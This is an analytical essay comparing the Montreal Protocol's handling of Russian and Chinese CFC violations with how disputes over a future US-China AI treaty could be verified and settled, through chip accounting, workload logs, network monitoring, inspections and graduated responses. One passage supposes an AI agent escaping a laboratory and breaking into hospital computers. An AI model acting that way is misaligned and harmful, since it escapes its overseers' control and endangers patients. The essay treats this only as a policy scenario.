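Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the members decide as a group how to respond to a violation, whereas under the Iran deal a country that felt wronged decided for itself. The protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Russia openly broke its limits in the 1990s, and factories in China secretly broke the ban in the 2010s. No other country appears to have resumed making the chemicals in response.

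### Who can raise a case, and what follows

The treaty's main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Industrialised countries had to stop making and using them by 1 January 1996, with a few exemptions, and developing countries by 2010. A Multilateral Fund helps developing countries pay for the change. Members may not trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that left would lose suppliers and customers.

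Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure (1998)*, a case can start in three ways. A member country can complain about another in writing, with supporting evidence. The secretariat, which is the treaty's permanent staff, can take up a possible violation it comes across in its work. A country can also report itself if it cannot comply despite its best efforts.

An accused country normally has three months to reply. The case then goes to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten member countries elected for two years. The committee tries to establish what happened and why, and looks for an "amicable solution". It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. A country involved in a case may join the discussion but may not help write the recommendation. The Meeting of the Parties, which includes every member, makes the final decision.

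The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* gives the Meeting of the Parties three options for responding to a noncompliant country. The Meeting can offer assistance, such as money, technology or training; issue a caution; or suspend some of the country's rights and privileges under the treaty, including those concerning trade and funding. None of these measures allows other members to exceed their own limits.

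In its first years the committee mostly sought missing data. In *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, Victor (1996) found that it asked 16 persistent non-reporters to explain themselves. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought data to the meeting or sent some shortly before. A threat to cut off Mauritania's money from the Multilateral Fund worked almost at once. Victor also noted that no country had ever used the formal dispute settlement clauses in multilateral environmental treaties, despite many violations.

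### Russia reports itself

Russia inherited most of the Soviet Union's CFC industry, and in 1992 it still made about a tenth of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals. In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine announced that they might not be able to meet their obligations. The committee treated the announcement as a self-report, although Russia had not called it one.

Russia had kept to its limits until then. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, records that Russia admitted this was because its industry had collapsed, not because of any policy. It now asked for up to five more years, financial help and no new restrictions on its exports. It argued that the fall of the Soviet Union was beyond its control and that the law should take this into account.

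The members responded in December 1995 with the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*. They granted no formal extension, but they let Russia keep exporting the chemicals to industrialised members among the former Soviet republics, such as Belarus and Ukraine, if it ensured that nobody resold them. They also recommended international aid, but required Russia to report its progress every year and made payments depend on its settling any problems with the committee.

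The decision's trade terms were vague. They permitted some exports without expressly banning the rest, and Werksman doubted that they imposed a ban at all. Several developing countries had wanted to shut Russia out of their markets altogether, and they had a commercial interest in doing so because they competed with Russia to supply those markets.

Russia protested that the members had chosen the harshest measure before trying milder ones, and it demanded a vote. The secretariat replied that by custom a single objection did not prevent a consensus. Russia therefore could not block the decision, whereas either side could block one in the consultative commissions of the arms treaties. Russia still stayed in the treaty, since leaving would have endangered its trade and its weak economy depended on the goodwill of the treaty's strongest supporters. From July 1996 it stopped exporting the chemicals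 to industrialised countries outside the former Soviet Union, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/31*.

### Paying the factories to close

Russia did not count as a developing country, so it could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. The money came instead from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. The World Bank's *Russia Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phaseout Project* (2004) describes a $60 million grant, approved in 1996 and divided into three instalments. Russia used about $52 million of it. Before releasing the second instalment, the facility required confirmation that Russia had satisfactorily answered the committee's questions.

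Russia missed the 1996 deadline. It used 13,955 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals that year, weighted by how much ozone each one destroys, and none of this was exempt. In 1998 the members accepted a Russian plan to finish the phase-out by June 2000. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, they would treat Russia like a member in good standing as long as it kept to the plan. They also formally cautioned Russia that if it did not, they would consider suspending its rights and cutting off its supplies of CFCs.

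Russia then missed its targets for both 1999 and 2000. Its production roughly doubled, from 14,196 weighted tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000, according to the World Bank. Businesses had little reason to change their equipment while CFCs were cheap, and the factories had little reason to stop selling to them. Foreign donors therefore paid for a separate programme of about $26 million, funded partly from the original grant, to compensate seven enterprises for closing their production lines.

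Russia stopped producing CFCs on 20 December 2000, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17*. Data for 2001 confirmed that it had completed the phase-out, five years after the original deadline. The members never carried out their threat of suspension. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35*, they recorded the missed targets and commended Russia for its efforts.

The World Bank concluded that few of the large users it had financed would have survived the phase-out without the project. The Bank was assessing its own work, though it did rate the Russian government's performance unsatisfactory. A wider review, the GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2010), covered more than $183 million in aid to formerly communist countries. It found that success had depended on both government commitment and money for private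 firms, and that 54 of the 71 companies financed were still in business.

### A banned gas in the air

Since 2006, countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. Old foam still leaks the gas, but the leaks should shrink as the stock runs down. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that its concentration in the atmosphere fell only half as fast after 2012 as it had before. They calculated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016.

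The researchers then tested innocent explanations. Old foam could be the source only if the share of its gas escaping each year had doubled in 15 years, which they thought improbable. Changes in upper-atmosphere circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, and their models reproduced this only when emissions rose. After 2012, CFC-11 levels at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases, and the researchers used wind patterns to trace that air to eastern Asia. They inferred that somebody was making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

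A month later, according to UNEP (2018), The New York Times and a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, pointed to eight factories in China. The following year, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) confirmed the region in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, using data from stations in South Korea and Japan. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000, and that most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest may have come from places too far from any station to be measured.

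### China's response

China investigated quickly but at first found little. Its embassy in London said inspectors had visited 19 foam companies and found CFC-11 at one, with six still under investigation (Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production*). That August, a check of 1,172 businesses found the chemical in raw materials at ten, Cooling Post reported, and the authorities closed two illegal plants. China Daily put the amount seized between 2010 and mid-2018 at 84 tonnes, just over 1 per cent of the extra emissions in a single year.

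China tightened enforcement in 2019. According to a Chinese paper published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the government set testing standards for foam ingredients and trained 370 local officers to carry out inspections and use portable detectors. Unannounced inspections that summer found that one company had bought and used 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11, ten times as much as the authorities had seized in the previous eight and a half years. Cooling Post reported that the case led to the country's first prison sentence for such an offence.

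The treaty's members seem to have handled the matter through talks and technical reports, without formally finding China in violation. Park, Western and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that the region's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, below their level before the rise. The region accounted for 60 per cent of the global decline, according to NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*, and nobody knows where the rest took place.

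The exposure in 2018 may not fully explain the decline in CFC-11. Park and colleagues also tracked two gases associated with making CFC-11, and these began to decline one to two years before CFC-11 did. Production may therefore have started to fall before the first article appeared.

### Management or enforcement?

In the 1990s the American lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign. They thought most violations came from unclear rules, a lack of money or skills, or the time that change takes. Punishment does little to fix these problems, and governments rarely have the will to impose it. The Chayeses therefore recommended managing violations through better reporting, discussion, clearer rules and practical help.

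The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high rates of compliance can be misleading, because governments may have promised little more than they would have done anyway. The three measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes countries depart from what they would do without it. A deeper treaty usually makes cheating more profitable, so it needs stronger enforcement.

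If breaking a rule saves a country $10 million and the other members detect half of all violations, a penalty has to exceed $20 million to make cheating unprofitable. If the members tighten the rule until breaking it saves $100 million, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. Embarrassment might deter a country from breaking the looser rule, but probably not the tighter one.

Russia's early record fits the argument Downs and his co-authors made. Russia complied while its factories had few customers, then broke the rule in the first year that it required larger cuts than the slump had already caused. The Chayeses could answer that Russia really was short of money and complied once it had help. But the help came with conditions, and the factories closed only after donors paid enough to make closing worthwhile, which changed the producers' incentives just as a fine would have.

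The violators in China knew the rule and could have obeyed it, so they needed policing. The Chinese government, by contrast, had little to gain from protecting small illegal factories, and publicity and discussion seem to have been enough to make it act. This was an easy test for the management school because the government had so little to lose by enforcing the ban.

Victor found that the committee's direct influence was evident only where countries could comply fairly easily, which favours the enforcement school. But he also found that the treaty's strict limits had made some countries reluctant to accept a tougher procedure, because they feared facing it themselves. Negotiators may therefore have to choose, at least at first, between a demanding treaty with weak enforcement and a less demanding one with strong enforcement.

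### What would carry over to AI

Self-reporting is the easiest part of the Protocol to copy. Suppose an AI treaty required every developer to protect its models against theft by foreign governments, and one company could not do so by the deadline. It could report this and receive more time and help from security engineers, depending on its measured progress. Anthropic's old safety policy, by contrast, gave Anthropic a reason to avoid such admissions.

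However, a company that just wanted to stay ahead could also claim it was unable to comply. Russia kept making CFCs for almost five years while it received aid. An AI developer would have to stop the dangerous activity while it was getting help, or the procedure would allow it to race.

The lack of a substitute is a greater difficulty for AI. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, and those that had invested in them wanted the ban to hold. A developer barred from training a more capable model has nothing equally valuable to sell instead. Russia's violation also gave Germany no reason to make CFCs again, but a company or government that secretly trains a stronger model may gain a lead that its rivals feel they must close. In this respect AI is more like missiles than refrigerants, so a procedure that handled CFC violations without retaliation might not prevent retaliation over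 AI.

Trade measures could partly work for an AI treaty too. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips or computing services to countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke its rules. That would pressure countries that depend on imports, as Russia depended on foreign goodwill in 1995. It would work less well against the United States or China, which have the most resources to develop their own supplies.

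Outside measurement would be the Montreal Protocol's hardest advantage to reproduce for AI. The accused did not control the instruments that detected the CFC-11 emissions, just as countries accused of nuclear tests do not control the sensors that detect them, and the gas stays in the air for decades. A data centre's electricity use and waste heat can show that it is busy, but not what it is training. Even for CFC-11, about five years passed between the rise in emissions and the first published finding. An AI company that broke a training limit for that long could release several generations of models before anyone noticed.

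## What could settle a dispute over an AI treaty

A government that secretly broke an AI treaty might gain from it within weeks, so the other parties would need to find out much faster than the five years it took with CFC-11. No such treaty exists yet. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's frontier AI, have agreed to talk and to set up a channel for incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on development that the other could accuse it of breaking. Researchers have drafted a treaty and studied how inspectors could verify compliance with one. Their work makes it possible to trace a hypothetical accusation from the first alarm to the last available response.

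### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which both governments confirmed (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

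Even a vague arrangement could prevent some disputes. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into computers at American hospitals, Beijing could explain that it was an accident before Washington took it for an attack. The tit-for-tat players who misread each other had no way to explain their moves. But Beijing's explanation alone would not prove that the escape was an accident, so Washington would still have to decide whether to believe it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", so the administration might also resist a neutral fact-finder.

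In November, after the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). If an officer approves a mission and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, one government could say that a human was involved and the other could deny it, even if they agreed on every fact.

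### Charges without a mutual commitment

The United States and China already accuse each other over AI. American prosecutors have charged people with smuggling Nvidia's advanced chips to China in breach of US export controls. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied abilities from OpenAI's models by training on their answers, a technique called distillation. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

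None of these charges concerns a promise the two governments made to each other. The export controls are American law, which China opposes and never agreed to enforce. Copying a model through its answers may break the developer's terms of service, and a court might find it illegal, but no AI treaty forbids it. The incident channel and the understanding on military AI come closest to mutual commitments. If China hid a serious incident, the United States could complain that this defeated the channel's purpose, but China could reply that nobody had said which incidents counted.

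The older charges would still affect a dispute over a future treaty. An American official who thinks Beijing tolerated chip smuggling will think it more likely to cheat from the start. Inspectors would also find it hard to locate smuggled chips, because the importer would leave them off any list it showed.

### Agreements that are easier or harder to check

In September Amodei wrote that some steps of his plan might be much harder than others, and warned that it would be difficult to verify whether authoritarian governments complied. That month he also asked the UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*).

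Possible agreements differ in what a cheat would gain and what an inspector would have to see. A duty to report accidents is probably the easiest to accept, since each side wants to hear about the other's accidents and gives up little by reporting its own. Both governments would also give up little by banning AI bioweapons, because they have already renounced biological weapons under a 1972 convention. But a ban would be much harder to verify, because ordinary biological research can look like weapons work. The 1972 convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. A limit on training general-purpose models would be the hardest to accept, since it would hold back both commercial and military uses, and whoever broke it could gain a lead in both.

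The two countries also start from unequal positions. In November, Amodei repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic had argued in May that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. But Salib (2026) says in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might get China to sign, but a country that signed under pressure and was still behind would have more reason to cheat than one that thought the deal was fair.

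The most detailed proposal for a training limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

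An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower rate, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the upper limit, while 10,000 would need a little over two days. The draft therefore allows small collections of chips and focuses on large ones.

### How inspectors could check a training limit

Inspectors would have to establish what the declared chips had been used for and whether there were any undeclared ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compare ways of doing this.

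Chip accounting starts with manufacturers' records. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre and use cameras to check that it stayed there. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because a developer can spread one training run over many buildings. A shortfall would be a warning sign, but even a small one matters, and it can have an innocent cause. If manufacturers had sold a million chips and inspectors found 990,000, the missing 10,000 might have broken down, or they might be completing a training run above the limit every two or three days.

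Inspectors visiting a data centre could count chips, check seals and see how the machines were connected. They could find an undeclared room full of chips, or cables joining clusters that the operator had declared separate. But they could not tell by looking whether a chip was being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

Inspectors could tell the difference by checking declared workloads. The operator would keep a log of every job, and inspectors would re-run a random sample on another computer to see whether they got the same results. They would also compare the log with the site's total capacity to check that the unlogged time was too short for a violation. The larger the data centre, the more complete the log has to be. At the rate assumed above, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 556,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in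 a 30-day month, so a forbidden run would take less than 8 per cent of its time. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would take less than 1 per cent.

Network monitoring relies on the fact that training a model produces far more traffic between chips than serving users does. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of corrections takes up about 200 gigabytes, while a page of text sent to a user takes up a few kilobytes. Inspectors could attach devices that record the traffic and compare it with the log. They could also cap the flow of data between groups of chips so that the groups could serve users but not train together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips and think minor changes to existing technology would be enough. A cheat might switch to training methods that exchange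 corrections less often.

Employees could reveal things that no instrument would record, such as an order to falsify the log or the address of a secret site. A treaty could protect and reward whistleblowers, and let inspectors interview staff about apparent inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies would recruit informants and intercept messages with or without a treaty, but a government may be unwilling to show others what its agencies find, as the United States was with its evidence on Russia's 9M729 missile.

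| Method | What it could miss | What it could expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Chips that never entered the records, and what the recorded chips do | The number and location of chips | Manual counts could start now; remote location checks need chips that resist tampering |
| Data-centre inspection | Work done by software, or between visits | Building layout, security and suppliers | Possible now if governments admit inspectors |
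| Checks on declared workloads | Jobs designed to pass the test, and work on undeclared chips | Code, data and models, unless a protected computer does the checking | Needs more research and a computer that both sides trust |
| Network monitoring | Training disguised as other traffic, and unmonitored sites | Potentially everything the chips send each other | Needs devices that both sides have examined; traffic caps may be simpler |
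| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations by a small, loyal group | Staff identities and unrelated secrets | Could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work |

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network devices, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. For now, they expect that a government could get around the three technical layers, and that the other three depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

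All of these methods are better at measuring the size of a training run than at judging whether the resulting model is dangerous. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards, while no comparable test can show in advance what harm an AI system will do. A treaty that banned "unsafe" models would therefore produce disputes that inspectors could not settle. A limit on the number of operations used in training is crude, but inspectors can compare a measured total with it, though the parties could still argue about whether later rounds of training count towards that total.

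### What an inspection gives away

Better access gives inspectors better evidence, but it can also make the inspected country less safe. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure a rival that a country is complying, but not so much that the rival could use the information to attack it. Where no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming even though both would be better off with an agreement.

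One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. To prove that it had no banned weapons, Iraq would have had to open sites that also protected its leaders. It had reason to fear that inspections would endanger them, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. A country can therefore refuse inspectors even when it has nothing illegal to hide, although its rivals will suspect that it does.

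Inspections of AI data centres would carry similar risks. An inspector who counts chips also learns where they are and how the building gets its power and cooling, which would help someone planning to sabotage the site. Some strategists expect states to attempt such sabotage. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

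Inspecting AI models carries a greater risk of theft than inspecting missiles did. An inspector at Votkinsk could look inside a canister but could not remove the missile. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fit on a two-terabyte drive, and whoever copied it would have the model itself. The country with the better models has more to lose from theft, so the same inspection rules may not affect both sides equally.

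AI may also offer a way around the problem that missiles did not. A protected computer could hold the operator's log and code, re-run a sample, and report only whether the results matched, so inspectors could check the operator's claims without seeing the model. But each government would need to be sure the other had not tampered with the computer, and the dispute over the H20 chip shows how readily one side suspects the other's hardware. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides build or guard together, though none yet exist for treaty verification.

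Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, but Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that governments are most likely to refuse such access. Traffic caps look promising because inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. Checking the log provides stronger evidence of what the chips did, but it may have to wait for the protected computers.

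### One alarm, then a second

Suppose that the United States and China have adopted the limit of 10²⁴ operations. China has declared that one of its data centres, with 20,000 H100s, only runs existing models for customers. American analysts conclude from its power use that it was training a model for six days in March. At half speed, the chips could have performed about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, five times the limit. China replies that the site was translating a large archive of documents.

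O'Neill's formula shows how seriously the United States should take this alarm. Suppose the United States put the chance of a violation at 5 per cent before it saw the power readings, and that the method detects 80 per cent of violations and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of innocent cases. Of 1,000 similar cases, 50 would be violations, and the method would detect 40 of them. The other 950 would be innocent, but 95 of them would set off an alarm. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be real, so the chance that China has broken the limit is about 30 per cent.

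An official who started with an estimate of 20 per cent, perhaps because of the smuggling cases, would raise it to 67 per cent after the same alarm.

Now a network monitor at the site raises a second alarm. If it has the same error rates as the power readings and its errors are independent of theirs, it would flag, on average, 32 of the 40 real violations and 9.5 of the 95 false alarms, so the chance of a violation rises to 77 per cent.

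That figure depends on the two methods making separate mistakes. An unusual but legal job might draw steady power and also make the chips exchange a lot of data, which would mislead both instruments. If the network monitor repeated half of the power monitor's false alarms, the chance of a violation after two alarms would be only 40 per cent. If it repeated 80 per cent of them, it would respond to innocent and guilty cases equally often, and the estimate would stay at 30 per cent. Officials need to ask whether one innocent explanation could account for both alarms before counting them as two pieces of evidence. A tip from an engineer at the site would add little if the engineer had only seen the same power readings, but much more if the engineer had been told to falsify the log.

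Shared weaknesses also make the absence of an alarm less reassuring. Two independent methods that each miss 20 per cent of violations would together miss 4 per cent. If both methods missed the same violations, they would together miss 20 per cent. After two reviews without an alarm, the chance of a hidden violation would be about 0.3 per cent if the methods were independent, and about 1.2 per cent if their misses and false alarms both coincided.

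An inspection might settle the matter in either direction. Suppose that inspectors arriving after the first alarm would find 90 per cent of violations and wrongly report a violation in 2 per cent of innocent cases. If they reported a violation, the estimated probability of one would rise from 30 to about 95 per cent. If they found nothing, it would fall to about 4 per cent, slightly below its level before the alarm. Inspection works only if the operator has kept the evidence. If the log is genuine, re-running parts of it should clear China quickly. If China has disguised the forbidden run as translation, false entries would fill about 19 per cent of a 30-day log, and a random check of 20 equal-sized entries would include at least one false entry 98.5 per cent of the time.

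All these rates are invented. Nobody has yet measured how often such methods would miss a violation or wrongly flag a compliant operator in a real data centre.

### The dispute under the draft treaty

Under the draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, the United States would first raise its concern with China and inform the treaty's governing bodies, and China would have to explain within days. If the explanation did not satisfy the United States, it could ask for help settling the matter and request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site.

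The weak point in the agreement Scher and colleagues propose is who decides disputes. They give control to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, because no agreement can work without them. With only two members, any majority has to include the accused. If a decision needed the council's approval, either country could block it, as each side could in the consultative commissions of the arms treaties. The council could later admit other countries, which might break a tie, although both founders would probably want members who sympathised with them.

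The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours. An AI treaty could copy that rule and use inspectors from countries that neither side controls. But no country is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments may fear the political damage of requesting a search that finds nothing, so frequent routine visits might work better for AI, since they don't require one country to accuse another.

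If China refused to admit the inspectors, the United States would have a clearer complaint. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation, and that other states could presume the refusal concealed a more serious one. The refusal would be easy to prove, but the presumption would be less reliable, for the reason Coe and Vaynman give. When Russia barred New START inspectors in August 2022, the United States did not presume that Russia was hiding extra warheads.

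The draft allows stronger enforcement than any of the arms treaties discussed earlier. Members would normally begin with measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on the project, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and must end once the danger has passed. In an emergency, a member could take them without trying the milder measures first.

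The draft treaty allows strikes because of the belief that one superintelligence could destroy everyone, which would make a later penalty useless. But the state that wants to strike would be the first to judge whether its evidence was credible and whether there was an emergency. The Iran deal's dispute procedure also let the accuser judge its own case. The result there was sanctions and more uranium, whereas here it could be the bombing of a nuclear power. A Chinese training run five times over the limit would be far from proof of superintelligence. The draft asks other members not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but China would have little reason to keep that promise if it believed it was innocent.

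### Responding at once or in stages

An immediate response deters cheating because the violator has little time to benefit from its lead. But it also means that a false alarm can end a treaty. Suppose each country reviews the other four times a year, both always comply, and any wrongful response ends the treaty. The table uses the error rates assumed above to compare four rules for deciding when to respond.

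| When a country responds | Chance that the treaty survives a year of full compliance | Chance of responding to a real violation |
|---|---|---|
| After any alarm | 43% | 80% |
| After two alarms that share half their false alarms | 66% | 64% |
| After two independent alarms | 92% | 64% |
| After an alarm and an inspection that reports a violation | 98% | 72% |

The inspection rule does best overall, mainly because inspectors can clear an innocent country. It misses only a few more violations than a rule of acting on any alarm. Its advantage shrinks if the inspectors arrive too late or the accused country can clean up the site before they come.

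A graduated response would match the severity of each measure to the strength of the evidence. At 30 per cent, the United States would have good reason to demand the log and send inspectors, but not to resume training that the treaty forbids. At 77 per cent, it might withhold chip exports or other benefits that it could later restore. Salib's trade pressure would fit at this stage, because a government can raise or lower it in small steps. Irreversible measures, such as destroying a data centre or training a more powerful model in reply, would require stronger evidence and an urgent danger. China would also need to know in advance what would end the pressure, as the Soviet Union did over Krasnoyarsk.

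One objection is that AI moves too fast for this. The Iran deal's procedure took at least 65 days, and treaty law normally requires three months' notice before a state suspends a treaty over a breach. In 65 days, the suspected data centre could perform 56 times the permitted number of operations. Even the few days China has to answer the first complaint would be enough for another illegal run. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI may have changed by the time negotiators finish their work. This applies to amending a treaty's limits as well as writing them.

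The parties could reduce this problem by separating the measures that stop further harm from those that punish. As soon as one side raised a complaint with a minimum of evidence, inspectors could disconnect the cables that let large groups of chips train together and seal a copy of the log. The chips could still serve customers in small groups. Even shutting down the whole site for two weeks would cost only about $13 million in lost computing time, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, which is a small sum for two governments trying to save a treaty. The accused would not have to admit anything, and the investigation could take a few weeks without allowing any violation to continue.

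A country could abuse this kind of freeze by making repeated complaints to interrupt its rival's business. The treaty could make the accuser pay if inspectors found nothing, or limit how many freezes a country can request each year. Inspectors should do the disconnecting by hand, or at least more than one party should have to approve it. Baker and colleagues recommend the second safeguard for monitoring systems that can also enforce the rules, and it would matter most for chips that can be switched off remotely. A freeze also does nothing about an undeclared site until someone finds it.

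How much time the parties have to settle a dispute depends on where they set the limit on training operations. Several openly available models from 2025 used more than 10²⁴ operations, including DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴. A country that exceeded a limit of 10²⁴ by a factor of five would at first gain little that others did not already have, so investigators could take weeks. They would have less time as researchers learned to train better models with fewer operations, which is one reason why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. A limit of 10²⁶ would leave much less time after a violation. But the violation would be easier to notice, because it would occupy a site with 100,000 chips for about 77 per cent of a month, instead of less than 1 per cent under the lower limit. Negotiators would have to weigh how easily a violation could be hidden against how soon it would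 become dangerous.

If the danger were only days away, a three-week inspection or a trade embargo would be too slow to help. A government that believed this would want to act on the first alarm, when the chance of a violation might be only 30 per cent. It is safer to keep both countries well short of the point where danger is days away, and to admit inspectors before anyone makes an accusation, as Anthropic has begun to do with its embedded evaluators.

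The United States and China could prepare without agreeing on a limit. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. Each country could offer one ordinary data centre for a trial. Their engineers would run legal jobs and simulated violations, without telling the other side which was which, and measure how often the instruments were wrong. The two governments could then use these error rates in a real dispute, and would know which methods tend to fail together. Soviet and American scientists did something similar when they measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites.
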